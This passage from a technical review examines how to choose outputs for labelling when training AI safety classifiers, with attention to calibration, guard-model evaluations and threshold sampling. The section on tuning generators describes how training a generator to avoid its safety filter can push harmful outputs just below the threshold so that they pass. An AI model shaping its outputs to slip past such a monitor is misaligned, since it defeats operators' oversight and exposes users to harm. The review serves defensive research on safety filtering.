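Bryan and colleagues first tried the straddle rule on a wavy surface in two dimensions. It needed 106 measurements on average to classify 99 percent of test points correctly, compared with 617 for random choice and 207 for a rule that always measured where the estimate was least certain. Another rule, which chose the point where the model was most evenly split about which side of the threshold it was on, had not reached 99 percent after 10,000 measurements. Once that rule found one point on the boundary, it measured only near that point. A developer who ranks outputs only by how evenly an ensemble splits between accepting and rejecting could have the same problem.

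Those measurements gave the surface's height as a number, which is much more informative than a yes-or-no label. In *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with yes-or-no answers. Their application was perception, where a researcher wants to know how strong a stimulus must be for people to detect it 75 percent of the time. The straddle was among the best methods in a simulated task with two variables, but with eight variables it did worse than spreading the tests evenly over the whole space.

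Letham and colleagues attribute this to noise. A yes-or-no answer with a 75 percent chance of "yes" has a standard deviation of 0.43, while the chance itself varies only between 0.5 and 1. The straddle kept choosing points at the edges of the space, where the model was very uncertain and a single answer barely reduced that uncertainty. Rules that estimated how each answer would affect the classification of all other points did better. A label with a 1 percent chance of being "unsafe" is less noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, but that is still ten times a 1 percent threshold.

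Neither set of experiments used text, and a language classifier has far more than eight features. Still, the results suggest that uncertainty about the decision should be only one factor in choosing which outputs to label. Developers should also consider how many other outputs each label would help to classify, as Kapoor and colleagues did.

### Whether the distinction is well defined

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use these two terms for too many different things. For a safety classifier, "aleatoric" might refer to disagreement among the people who labelled the training data, disagreement among those who labelled the test data, the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training, or the average entropy of the current ensemble members, all of which can differ. BALD subtracts the average entropy, but the paper shows that with little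 data this can be a very poor estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training.

An ensemble can reveal what the model hasn't learned only if its members make different predictions. If none of the eight members had learned anything about the phrase "Glasgow smile", they might all output 0.5. BALD would then be zero, and the sentence would look as ambiguous as "He went down hard", although a few labels would resolve the uncertainty.

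The paper also argues that the amount of doubt that data can remove depends on the output, how the classifier learns, and which labels the developer intends to collect. The commenter's contrast between uncertainty in the model and uncertainty in the world is therefore too simple, because changing the classifier or its inputs can turn one into the other.

A developer choosing the next batch does not need a permanent division between model uncertainty and output ambiguity, however. The paper proposes starting from the decision and defining uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available action. If the decision is whether to accept an output, that definition gives V(p), the value of a label that settles one output. If the goal is to report accurate probabilities, the equivalent measure is entropy. The developer can then judge a planned batch by how much its labels would reduce V, averaged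 over the outputs the system will handle. The savings in the table above are an idealised version of this reduction, since they assume that the labels reveal which half of the ensemble is right.

BALD also works better in practice than the criticism might suggest. In the paper's comparisons, plain entropy often better estimated how much doubt unlimited data would remove, yet using BALD to choose which examples to label produced better classifiers. The paper tentatively suggests that this is because BALD more closely tracks how much the model will learn from the next label, and a developer with a small budget is mostly concerned with the next few labels. BALD's estimates still come from the model's own probabilities, which may be wrong, and the paper recommends checking them against outside data.

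## When the scores are not true probabilities

The sampling rules depend on calibration to different degrees. Random sampling ignores the scores, so wrong scores don't affect it. Threshold-region sampling only needs the scores to rank outputs sensibly near the cut-off, as long as the operator sets the cut-off by a refusal rate or a quality test. Squaring every score, for example, would make the probabilities wrong but preserve the ranking, so an operator who reset the cut-off by the same test would get the same outputs on each side. Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood used scores this way when comparing classifiers during training. They set each threshold so that the filter changed the distribution of completions by a fixed amount, a KL divergence of 0.5. For a single prompt, that corresponds to accepting about 61 percent of completions, whatever the scores' absolute values.

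The argument for labelling outputs that score near 0.5 depends on the classifier being calibrated at 0.5. Shlegeris's factor of nine depends on calibration in the extreme tail, at scores of 0.009 and 0.001, but he called his own classifier "extremely uncalibrated".

### Extra copies of unsafe examples

Redwood's classifier is miscalibrated, probably in part because Redwood repeated injurious examples up to five times each in the training data. This can turn a true risk of 1 percent into a score of about 0.048. Of 1,000 completions with that risk, 10 would be injurious, and five copies of each would give the classifier 50 injurious examples and 990 safe ones.

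In general, k copies of every unsafe example multiply the reported odds by k. A developer can recover the true probability p from a reported score s with

p = s / (s + k × (1 − s)).

With k = 5, and if nothing else distorts the scores, a reported score of 0.5 means a true probability of 0.17, and a reported 0.05 means about 0.01. Only one in six of the outputs chosen by uncertainty sampling would then be unsafe, and each label would provide 0.65 bits of information instead of 1. Outputs with a true probability of 0.5 would score 0.83. Redwood's final threshold of about 0.18 percent would correspond to a true risk of 0.036 percent, or 1 in 2,800. If Redwood trained its 2021 demonstration the same way, the nominal 10 percent cut-off corresponded to a true risk of about 2.2 percent, which fits Shlegeris's warning that the actual chance of injury was much lower.

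The full factor of five probably applied. Redwood's initial training set had 166,210 examples, 10 percent of them injurious. Including five copies of each injurious example would raise that share to about 36 percent, still short of the balance Redwood was aiming for.

Shlegeris's factor of nine still holds after the copying, because scores of 0.009 and 0.001 correspond to true risks of about 0.0018 and 0.0002. But labellers would need about 550 labels, instead of 111, to find a miss at a score of 0.009.

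Redwood also favoured prompts that were likely to lead to violence, which helps explain why 10 percent of the initial training examples were injurious but only 2.4 percent of the test set. Choosing violent prompts gives the classifier more fight scenes but doesn't change how often each kind of fight scene is injurious, so a classifier that could represent every kind of scene would still learn the right probabilities. Copying injurious examples, by contrast, raises the rate of injury within each kind of scene, so even a perfect learner would produce inflated scores.

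The "unsure" labels, which Ziegler and colleagues counted as injurious, push scores up further. If labellers call 1 percent of one kind of completion injurious and another 1 percent unsure, the classifier learns a risk of 2 percent. If the developer also includes each example with either label five times in the training data, the score rises to 0.093. No single formula can undo this, because the share of unsure answers varies from one kind of completion to another. Counting unsure answers as injurious can also change the ranking. A kind that is injurious 0.5 percent of the time and unsure 3 percent of the time scores higher than one that is injurious 2 percent of the time and never unsure. Redwood did this deliberately, out of caution, but as a result a band near the threshold contains more ambiguous outputs than a band chosen by the true risk of injury would.

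### Labels chosen by score

Choosing outputs by score, like choosing violent prompts, distorts the scores only where the classifier cannot distinguish two kinds of output. Suppose a developer uses a large, slow model to pick outputs for labelling and trains a small, fast one to filter outputs. The pool has 1,000 sentences containing the word "shot": 100 about guns, of which 50 are unsafe, and 900 about photography, of which 9 are unsafe. The small model can't distinguish the two kinds, so the most accurate score it can give every sentence is 59/1,000, or 0.059. The large model can, and the developer uses its scores to label all the gun sentences but only a tenth of the photography ones. About 51 of those 190 labels are "unsafe", so the small model learns to give every sentence a score of about 0.27.

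Importance weights correct this by counting each label 1/p times, where p is the probability that the rule would select that output. Each gun sentence counts once and each photography sentence ten times, which brings the average back to 0.059. This works only if the rule could have selected any output. If it labels only outputs within a band, weighting can't correct for the outputs outside the band.

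The developer also has to record each output's chance of being selected when drawing the sample. In *Redwood Research's current project*, Shlegeris describes drawing prompts with the wrong weighting while measuring the quality of Redwood's stories. He then had to work out how to estimate quality from that data and how large the error bars should be.

The weights increase variance. Suppose a pool has 100,000 outputs, 1,000 of them in a band near the threshold. The developer labels the whole band and a random 1,000 of the other 99,000. Labels from the band get a weight of 1 and the others get a weight of 99. For estimating an average over the pool, these 2,000 labels are about as precise as 1,020 random ones, according to the standard formula (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). The labels in the band add almost no precision, and one unsafe output found outside the band counts as much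 as 99 found inside it.

Weighting also removes part of the reason for choosing labels near t. Weighted training is meant to minimize log loss over the whole pool, but the argument extended from Mussmann and Liang relies on the effect that labels near t have on training when they are unweighted. A developer who accepts that argument should probably train without weights and correct the scores afterwards.

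The distortion is worse if the developer labels 1,000 accepted outputs, finds 9 misses and adds only those 9 to the training set. This selects examples by label, as Redwood's copying did, but without any safe examples to balance them. Importance weights cannot correct this, because the safe outputs had no chance of being included. The developer should also add the 991 outputs labeled safe.

### Recalibrating on a random sample

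Recalibration uses a separate random sample of labelled outputs to fit a formula that turns the trained classifier's scores into probabilities. The classifier itself does not change. The most common formula is temperature scaling. For two classes, it divides the log-odds of every score by one number, T, chosen to give the lowest log loss on the sample. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores.

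Temperature scaling cannot correct the shift in scores caused by training on extra copies of unsafe examples. It divides the log-odds by a constant T, so a score of 0.5, which has log-odds of zero, stays at 0.5. Training on five copies of each unsafe example adds log 5, or about 1.6, to every log-odds, and subtracting log 5 corrects this. Platt scaling, which both scales and shifts the log-odds, can correct this shift as well as the overconfidence or underconfidence that temperature scaling corrects.

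The table shows how different the two errors are. The middle column assumes five copies of each unsafe example, and the last assumes an overconfident classifier whose correct temperature is 2.

| Reported score | True risk with five copies | True risk if T should be 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.091 |
| 0.009 | 0.0018 | 0.087 |
| 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.031 |

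Extra copies make a strict threshold stricter than it looks, while overconfidence makes it much laxer. With the overconfident classifier, a nominal threshold of 1 percent accepts outputs with a true risk of up to 9 percent. Outputs scored 0.009 are less than three times as risky as outputs scored 0.001, rather than nine times. Labelling near the threshold still finds more misses, but 1,000 labels at a score of 0.001 would find about 31, compared with the 1 expected from Shlegeris's reasoning.

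The random sample has to be large because few outputs are unsafe. If 2 percent of traffic is unsafe, 1,000 random labels include about 20 unsafe outputs, and the estimated shift could easily be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Most of the sample will also lie far from the threshold, so the corrected scores near t are reliable only if the formula has the right shape there.

Shlegeris suggests that if a classifier has rejected 99 completions of a prompt and accepts the 100th, it may be unusually likely to be wrong about that one. Scores calibrated over all completions can therefore understate the risk of those released by a resampling system like Redwood's. He proposes making the filter stricter as the number of rejections for a prompt grows. A developer could also draw the recalibration sample from released outputs, though few of those would be unsafe.

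### What it takes to check the tail

The number of labels needed to check a score depends heavily on where the score is. Suppose a developer labels n outputs that all score about 0.01 and wants to know whether 1 percent of them really are unsafe. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of the observed rate. For an interval of plus or minus 0.3 percentage points, n has to be

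1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.003² ≈ 4,200.

About 42 of those 4,200 labels would be "unsafe". The same relative precision of 30 percent either way takes about 43 labels at a score of 0.5 and about 43,000 at 0.001. A developer can therefore check the assumption behind labelling at 0.5 in an afternoon, but the factor of nine is hard to confirm. With 4,200 labels at 0.009 and another 4,200 at 0.001, labellers would find about 38 misses in the first group and 4 in the second, and the 95 percent interval for the ratio would run from roughly 3 to 25.

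Batches chosen near the threshold can also serve as this check if the developer draws them at random from the band. After a few rounds, the share of "unsafe" labels gives the true risk near t without any formula. This number matters most to an operator who sets t according to how much harm each kind of error does.

### How well calibrated guard models are

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* tested nine openly available guard models on 12 public datasets of prompts and responses. It reduced every verdict to safe or unsafe and measured the expected calibration error. The best guard for prompts, WildGuard, had an average error of 14.4 percent, and the best for responses, MD-Judge, had 11.4 percent, both above the paper's 10 percent threshold for poor calibration. The worst averages were around 28 percent for both tasks. For WildGuard and two of the Llama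 Guard models, most predictions on one test set had a confidence above 90 percent, much higher than their accuracy justified.

Calibration was worse on prompts written to trick a model into misbehaving. WildGuard still had an F1 score of 92.8 percent on these prompts, but its calibration error was 34.9 percent. Calibration also varied with the model that generated the responses. The first Llama Guard had an error of 10.5 percent on responses by Llama 2 and 49.4 percent on responses by Solar, although these subsets had only 69 and 45 responses. A developer who switches to a new generator should therefore check the scores again, even if the classifier stays the same.

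Temperature scaling helped only a little. Each guard's temperature was chosen on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied to all the datasets. For responses, average error fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points for eight of the nine guards and rose for MD-Judge. Choosing the temperature on 100 examples from the same source as the test data worked better. Another method, contextual calibration, needs no labels. It feeds the guard a blank input and corrects for any bias towards safe or unsafe in the guard's verdict. This reduced average error on prompts for every guard except WildGuard, whose error rose from 14.4 to 24.1 percent. WildGuard rated a blank prompt 99.5 percent safe, so the correction multiplies its odds of harm by about 200.

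A newer paper, *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 guards on seven datasets and found somewhat smaller errors. Llama Guard 4 had an average error of 12.7 percent, and the largest version of Qwen3Guard had 13.8 percent. The paper's own guard, which classifies a text by whether it is easier to reconstruct when assumed safe or when assumed unsafe, had the lowest average error, 8.8 percent. The two studies are hard to compare because they measured errors of 13.9 and 7.7 percent for the same version of Llama Guard 3 on XSTest.

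Lek and colleagues also show that good ranking does not guarantee good calibration. The same version of Qwen3Guard was the best of the 13 at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones, but seven others had lower calibration errors. This supports the idea that threshold-region sampling can work even when the scores should not be read as probabilities.

Neither study provides much evidence about strict thresholds. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* sorted predictions into 15 bins, so all outputs with scores below 0.067 shared one bin. If a guard gave scores of 0.001 to outputs with a true risk of 0.01, it would understate the danger tenfold, but this would add at most 0.9 percentage points to its calibration error. Log loss is more sensitive to such mistakes. In the comparison by Lek and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 had a middling calibration error, but its average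 log loss was 1.69, while no other guard exceeded 0.65, so Llama Guard 4 probably made some of its mistakes with near-total confidence.

Harmful responses are also far more common in the datasets than in ordinary traffic. In the first study's BeaverTails sample, 55 percent of responses were unsafe. Suppose 2 percent of a product's outputs are unsafe, and that unsafe outputs look the same in both places, as do safe ones. A guard perfectly calibrated on that sample would then overstate the odds of harm in the product by a factor of about 60. The arithmetic is the same as for extra copies, with k = 60.

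Some guards do not even provide a usable ranking. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that gives only a verdict with one that writes out its reasoning first. The verdict-only guard had a calibration error of 4.3 percent, which fitting a single temperature reduced to 1.5 percent. The reasoning guard gave 99.8 percent of its outputs a score of almost exactly 0 or 1. When false rejections were limited to 1 percent, it kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful content it catches. An operator cannot sample near a threshold if almost nothing scores near it, and uncertainty sampling fails for the same reason.

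Developers can also try to improve calibration during training. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards to be more robust to paraphrasing. This cut the calibration error of Llama Guard models on BeaverTails by 35 to 40 percent, but the error was still 23 to 29 percent for two versions of Llama Guard 3. *UniGuard* (2026) shows a guard the same case in several formats and penalises confidence that exceeds the average probability given to the right answer. By default it penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence, on the grounds that a human reviewer can handle a doubtful case. That is sensible for a product, but it may leave scores too close to 0.5, which would lead a developer to overestimate how much they would learn from labelling those cases.

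### Tuning the generator to pass its filter

Training can change the generator as well as the classifier. Shlegeris planned to train a generator to produce safe completions without a filter, probably by reinforcement learning with Redwood's classifier as the reward. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2026) warn about the related practice of training a generator to avoid being blocked and then keeping the filter in place. They argue that this often produces outputs that score just below the threshold. Small scoring errors there can change the filter's decision, so the system accepts more harmful outputs and rejects more harmless ones.

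Such training could also spoil the calibration near t. Suppose 1,000 outputs score about 0.009 and 9 of them are unsafe. The generator then learns to rephrase 50 unsafe outputs that the system used to reject, so that they score about 0.009 too. Now 59 of the 1,050 outputs at that score are unsafe, or 5.6 percent. Labellers would find a miss about every 18 labels instead of every 111, so labels just below the threshold would become much more useful.

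Ball and Haupt prove that a system with the best possible threshold does worst on outputs at that threshold. The proof assumes that as an output's score rises, the value of accepting it never increases and the value of rejecting it never decreases. The loss therefore has the same shape as V, the value of a label that settles whether to accept one output. A labeller removes the loss by settling that question. Ball and Haupt's method, Boundary Guidance, instead trains the generator to avoid outputs near the threshold by rewarding the sum of helpfulness and the distance between the score and the threshold.

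They tested it on four generators, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter and a threshold of 0.5. A language model judged the results. Average harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 3, fell for all four generators, including from 0.19 to 0.04 for one with 7 billion parameters. Helpfulness rose significantly for two generators and did not change significantly for the other two. On prompts designed to defeat safety training, the share of the 7-billion-parameter generator's outputs scoring below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 87 to 97 percent.

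The evidence for the warning is weaker. Ball and Haupt argue that training a generator only to avoid its filter pushes outputs towards the threshold, but they never trained one this way, so they didn't measure the effect. The benefit of the distance term is also uncertain. When they trained four generators on the helpfulness reward alone, harmfulness in three of them fell nearly as much as it did with the distance term, or more. Only the fourth, Gemma 2, was significantly less harmful with the distance term.

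The reward would also need changing for a strict threshold. At t = 0.5, an output can gain at most 0.5 by being clearly safe or clearly unsafe. At t = 0.01, a clearly safe output would gain 0.01 and a clearly unsafe one 0.99, so the generator would learn to write harmful text for the filter to catch. Dividing the distance by the largest possible distance on that side of the threshold would remove the imbalance, though Ball and Haupt did not test this.

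A generator trained this way produces few outputs near the threshold to label. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that if the classifier is confidently wrong about some kind of harm, their method might make the generator produce more of it. Those outputs would score far below t, where neither threshold-region sampling nor uncertainty sampling would select them.

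## Experiments that compared the sampling rules

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that compared all three rules on a language-model safety classifier with a strict threshold. The closest experiment is in *Value-Aware Active Learning* (Sayin, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which compared random, uncertainty and threshold-region sampling, but on classifiers that sort text into several classes and can abstain. Other studies compare random sampling with labelling near one score, usually 0.5.

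### Classifiers that can decline to answer

In the systems that Sayin and colleagues have in mind, the usual fallback is a person, who takes over when the classifier declines. They give a right answer a value of 1, a declined input 0 and a wrong answer −k, so k is the number of right answers needed to make up for one wrong answer. If a classifier declines a share ρ of its inputs and gets a share α of the others right, its average value is

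value = (1 − ρ) × (α − k × (1 − α)).

Suppose a classifier is given 1,000 tweets, labels 680 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines to label the other 300. With k = 8, its value is (680 − 8 × 20) / 1,000, or 0.52. The value is 1 for a classifier that labels every tweet correctly and 0 for one that always declines.

An answer that is right with probability τ is worth τ − k × (1 − τ) on average, which is positive only if τ is above k/(k + 1). So the classifier declines to answer if its confidence in the most likely class is below 0.67 for k = 2, 0.80 for k = 4 or 0.89 for k = 8. With k = 0, it always answers. This rule is equivalent to the cost formula for t with C_reject = 1 and C_miss = k, because the classifier answers only if its chance of being wrong is below 1/(k + 1). For k = 8, t is 0.11.

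The experiment used four public datasets:

- tweets about US airlines, sorted into negative, neutral and positive
- Clinc150, a set of short requests such as changing the volume, with 150 equally common intents
- DBPedia, which sorts Wikipedia content into nine categories, the largest with 52 percent of the texts
- tweets sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neither, with about 6 percent hate speech

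The classifier was logistic regression on text encoded with either TF-IDF or MPNet. TF-IDF counts words and short phrases and gives more weight to rare ones. MPNet is a pretrained language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. Each run started with one labelled example per class and added 5, 10, 20 or 30 labels per round.

Uncertainty sampling chose the texts with the smallest gap between the two most likely classes. Threshold sampling chose the texts whose top confidence was closest to the threshold, k/(k + 1), on either side. A variant chose the texts closest to the threshold among only those the classifier would decline. The table gives some of the published values for batches of 30.

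| Dataset and encoding | k | Uncertainty | Random | Threshold, both sides | Threshold, declined only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, TF-IDF | 0 | 0.896 | 0.865 | 0.896 | – |
| Hate speech, TF-IDF | 4 | 0.450 | 0.574 | 0.585 | 0.587 |
| Hate speech, TF-IDF | 8 | 0.191 | 0.408 | 0.502 | 0.497 |
| Hate speech, MPNet | 8 | 0.411 | 0.453 | 0.451 | 0.461 |
| DBPedia, TF-IDF | 4 | 0.431 | 0.530 | 0.438 | 0.479 |
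| DBPedia, TF-IDF | 8 | 0.182 | 0.330 | 0.392 | 0.381 |
| DBPedia, MPNet | 4 | 0.702 | 0.672 | 0.592 | 0.600 |
| DBPedia, MPNet | 8 | 0.452 | 0.513 | 0.420 | 0.430 |

At k = 0, the confidence threshold is zero, so threshold sampling picks the texts with the lowest confidence. This is almost the same rule as uncertainty sampling, and the two tied on hate speech. The declined-only variant has nothing to choose from at k = 0 because the classifier never declines. At k = 8, threshold sampling did best, and uncertainty sampling fell far behind random sampling. The test set has 4,957 tweets, so threshold sampling's lead of 0.094 over random sampling equals about 466 extra right answers, or about 52 wrong answers corrected.

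With MPNet, that lead disappeared. The declined-only variant was still 0.008 ahead of random sampling on hate speech, but that is a difference of only four or five correct answers. On DBPedia with k = 4, random sampling beat both threshold rules with either encoding, and uncertainty sampling did best with MPNet.

Threshold sampling beat uncertainty sampling and random sampling in most of the comparisons by Sayin and colleagues, but the results don't support their introduction's claim that it consistently outperformed every alternative. Four datasets, two encodings and three positive values of k give 24 comparisons at batches of 30. Threshold sampling had a higher value than uncertainty sampling in 19 of them and a higher value than random sampling in 17. Six of the wins over each came on Clinc150, where no rule reached a value of 0.16. Uncertainty sampling lost to random sampling in 10 of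 the 12 comparisons with TF-IDF, but with MPNet each won five and two were ties.

They also tried labelling the texts the classifier was most certain about. On hate speech with TF-IDF and k = 8, the value was −0.734, much worse than declining every tweet. A classifier that answered everything and was right 81 percent of the time would have the same value, and always choosing the largest class would be right 77 percent of the time. Labelling only confident cases had apparently made the classifier more confident without teaching it much about the smaller classes.

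The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars, and a different set of starting examples could have changed the results. It is also unclear how many labels were used for each result. The stated procedure stops once people have labelled 30 percent of the training set. But on hate speech with TF-IDF and k = 8, random sampling's value rises from 0.198 with batches of 5 to 0.408 with batches of 30. Batch size makes no difference to a random sample of a given size, so the runs with larger batches probably had more labels. The sampling rules can still be compared at the same batch size. The paper's conclusion calls it work in progress and states that the authors cannot claim in general that threshold sampling is better.

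### The effect of a fixed confidence threshold

Some of uncertainty sampling's low values have little to do with how well the classifier learned to tell classes apart. On Clinc150 with MPNet, uncertainty sampling produced a classifier that was right 96 percent of the time when it had to answer everything, yet its value was zero at k = 2, 4 and 8. Uncertainty sampling ignores k, so this should be the same classifier in every case. Its value was zero because it was so underconfident that almost none of its answers reached a confidence of 0.67.

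If that classifier had answered everything at k = 8, its value would have been 0.96 − 8 × 0.04 = 0.64, compared with the highest published value of 0.048 for that setting. The same calculation gives 0.748 on DBPedia with MPNet (highest published value 0.513) and 0.478 with TF-IDF (highest published value 0.392). In all three settings, uncertainty sampling without a threshold would have scored higher than every rule in the paper.

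Sayin and colleagues chose logistic regression partly because they expected it to produce calibrated scores. They mention that an operator could instead adjust the threshold on separate labelled data, but they used a threshold of k/(k + 1) throughout their experiment. Sampling rules therefore did better if they happened to produce scores high enough to pass that threshold. Training mainly on doubtful texts seems to have kept the scores low.

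The correction doesn't help uncertainty sampling on hate speech. With TF-IDF and k = 8, answering everything would give 0.896 − 8 × 0.104, or 0.064, which is less than the published 0.191. Some threshold in between might have done better, but the other rules' classifiers might also have gained from an adjusted threshold. The experiment is therefore informative about which rule is best for an operator who takes t directly from costs and never checks calibration, but much less so for one who recalibrates after each round or sets t by a refusal rate.

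### From declining to blocking

Even the strictest threshold in this experiment, t = 0.11 (k = 8), is lax for a safety classifier. A threshold of 0.01 would need k = 99. On hate speech with TF-IDF, uncertainty sampling was 0.02 ahead of random sampling at k = 2, 0.12 behind at k = 4 and 0.22 behind at k = 8. The gap may keep growing at stricter thresholds, but the experiment didn't test any.

A classifier that can decline to answer has two thresholds, while a safety filter has one. With two classes and k = 8, the classifier would answer "safe" when p is below 0.11 and "unsafe" when p is above 0.89, so threshold sampling would label outputs near both scores. The filter blocks everything above t, which is far from 0.89. The value formula also counts every wrong answer equally, whereas a filter's operator worries mostly about misses.

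Logistic regression is a limited but relevant test, because some safety classifiers are probes (small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations), and many probes are logistic regressions. MPNet is the closer match to a probe, because a language model supplies the features in both cases. The threshold rules had a smaller and less consistent advantage with MPNet.

Shlegeris advised labelling outputs that the system barely accepts and ignoring those it rejects. The declined-only variant does the opposite, and it beat the two-sided rule in 18 of the 24 comparisons, usually by a small amount. This fits V, under which a label just on the rejected side of the threshold is worth as much as one just on the accepted side. Sayin and colleagues attribute the result to the variety of texts in each batch. When k is high, few texts are above the confidence threshold, and the study found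 that the two-sided rule selected texts that were more similar to one another. A safety filter that accepts most of its traffic may not have this shortage of accepted texts. The study did not test a rule that labels only texts the system barely accepts, so there is no direct evidence about Shlegeris's version.

A test at a strict threshold would also need far more labelled data. The final classifier of Ziegler and colleagues missed 2 of 2,447 injurious completions. If another sampling rule had left 4 misses, chance could easily explain the difference. To have a 50 percent chance of detecting that one rule halves the misses, a developer would need a test set on which the worse classifier misses about 23 injurious completions. If that classifier missed 2 in every 2,447, the test set would need about 28,000 of them.

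### Finding the score that separates the classes

When one class is rare, a score of 0.5 may not mark the real point of doubt. Nuggehalli, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithm for Deep Active Learning under Imbalance via Optimal Separation*, argue that most examples around 0.5 often belong to the common class, so uncertainty sampling collects few examples of the rare one. Their method, DIRECT, first looks for a better score. For two classes, each round works as follows:

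1. Sort the pool by the classifier's score.
2. Spend half of the round's labels finding the cut-off that separates the classes with the fewest errors. The method samples within a range of scores and narrows the range as labels arrive.
3. Spend the other half on the unlabelled examples closest to that cut-off.

If harm becomes more common as the score rises, the cut-off with the fewest errors is the score at which the true probability of harm is 50 percent. The cost formula gives the same cut-off when both kinds of error are equally bad. For a classifier trained on five copies of each unsafe example, as Redwood's probably was, that cut-off would be a reported score of about 0.83. DIRECT labels near this cut-off, so it is close to uncertainty sampling with the calibration corrected. Its success supports labelling where the true probability is 50 percent rather than at a threshold set by the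 cost formula for unequal errors.

Nuggehalli and colleagues ran their experiments on images, averaged the results of four trials, and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies in each class. If 1 percent of examples belong to the rare class, missing one of them lowers balanced accuracy as much as 99 false alarms. On an imbalanced set of photographs of digits, DIRECT needed over 80 percent fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same balanced accuracy. So labels near a true 50 percent can be useful even when the measure of success treats misses as much worse than false alarms. But the networks still predicted the class with the highest predicted probability, so this doesn't show which labels are best for a system that blocks at 1 percent.

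In a two-class test with 20 percent random label errors, the existing methods did worse than random sampling, while DIRECT still saved more than 60 percent of the labels. Another rule picked the examples most likely to belong to the rare class, much like the relevance sampling that Lewis and Gale rejected. It found more examples of that class than DIRECT but gave lower balanced accuracy.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4o as the Gold Standard*, adapted the idea to text. They wanted to filter 13.5 million passages of web text by topic or quality, which would have cost about $67,000 if they had run GPT-4o on every passage. Their system, SIEVE, trains a much smaller language model to imitate GPT-4o's decisions. It processes passages one at a time and gets a GPT-4o label only if the small model's score is within the range that probably contains the cut-off with the fewest errors.

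Zhang and colleagues used SIEVE to train a small model to select passages about climate. With 7,500 labels, at a total cost of $120, the model agreed with GPT-4o about as often as GPT-4o agreed with itself. They report that SIEVE needed between a third and a sixth as many labels as random sampling, and did two to three times better than sampling near 0.5. This is the clearest evidence with a language-model classifier that labelling near a reported score of 0.5 can waste labels when one class is rare. But SIEVE labelled near the score threshold that produced the fewest errors, which treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad.

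A developer could adapt either method to a strict threshold by weighting the errors differently, though neither paper tries this. If each miss counts as 99 errors and each false rejection as one, the best cut-off moves to the score where the true risk is 1 percent. The method would then find t from labels, without needing calibrated scores. But the search would be noisier, because only about 1 in 100 labels near t would be unsafe, and each of those would move the estimate a long way.

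### Few labels and many features

Țifrea and colleagues theorized that labels near the boundary can mislead a classifier that has more features than labels. They tested this on 15 datasets from fields such as finance and chemistry, each with more than 100 features. They balanced the classes, removed examples that a linear classifier got wrong, and started each run with six randomly chosen labeled examples. They compared random sampling with boundary sampling at every labeling budget up to a quarter of the number of features, using 100 different starting samples.

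For most datasets, random sampling was more likely than boundary sampling to give the lower error over a wide range of numbers of labels. Boundary sampling usually caught up as labels accumulated, but on one dataset with 4,296 features it had not caught up after more than 1,000 labels. When boundary sampling did better, its gains were often smaller than its possible losses. Using the true boundary to choose examples made the results even worse, so a poor early classifier did not cause boundary sampling's higher error.

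Sayin and colleagues' results show a similar reversal. At k = 0 on Clinc150 with TF-IDF, random sampling beat uncertainty sampling 0.405 to 0.173 with batches of 5. With batches of 30, which probably meant more labels, uncertainty sampling won 0.721 to 0.704.

Boundary sampling did much better when Țifrea and colleagues removed the quarter or half of the pool closest to the boundary, and it then beat random sampling for many budgets. However, they located that boundary with a classifier trained on all the labels, which a developer does not have. Excluding the examples closest to the current classifier's boundary did not help. Mixing in random examples, as OpenAI's strategy does, did not fully solve the problem either, and random sampling alone was still better for a large share of the budgets.

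These classifiers used a decision threshold of 0.5, so the results count equally against uncertainty sampling and two-sided threshold-region sampling. The results are most relevant to a new probe. For a probe with 4,096 input activations, one label for every four features comes to 1,024 labels, which may be more than a developer has for a new kind of harm. That developer has some reason to start by labeling randomly chosen outputs and move towards those near a boundary later.

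### Rare abuse and rare hate speech

Uncertainty sampling had both its best and its worst results in tests on abusive text. For *Is More Data Better?*, Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022) built pools of 20,000 Wikipedia comments or tweets in which 50, 10 or 5 percent were abusive. They trained DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, starting with 20 labeled examples found partly by keyword and adding 50 at a time, up to 2,000. They ran each experiment three times.

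Uncertainty sampling beat random sampling in every pool, and by more when abuse was rare. Its batches contained a higher proportion of abuse than the pool, which made the training set more balanced. On Wikipedia comments with 5 or 10 percent abuse, it scored two to four points higher than random sampling on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for abusive and non-abusive text. With 5 percent abuse, it reached 0.855, compared with 0.807 for training on all 20,000 comments. As in Lewis and Gale's experiment, the training procedure was probably making poor use of the full set.

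Kirk and colleagues also trained classifiers on Wikipedia comments and tested them on tweets, and did the reverse. Uncertainty sampling's lead over random sampling was larger on the unfamiliar dataset. This gives some support to the commenter's hope that labelling examples scored near 0.5 helps a classifier learn distinctions that carry over to other text. But the abuse in both datasets is mostly explicit, so it is easier to recognise in a new setting than an implied injury or a disguised request.

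Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, ran a newer comparison of random sampling and eight other rules, with the same kind of model and even rarer targets. One task was to find world news, which they had cut to 1 percent of a set of news articles. The other was to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.3 percent of a set of social media comments. Every run started with 50 target texts and 50 others and added 1,000 labels. They repeated each run 25 times.

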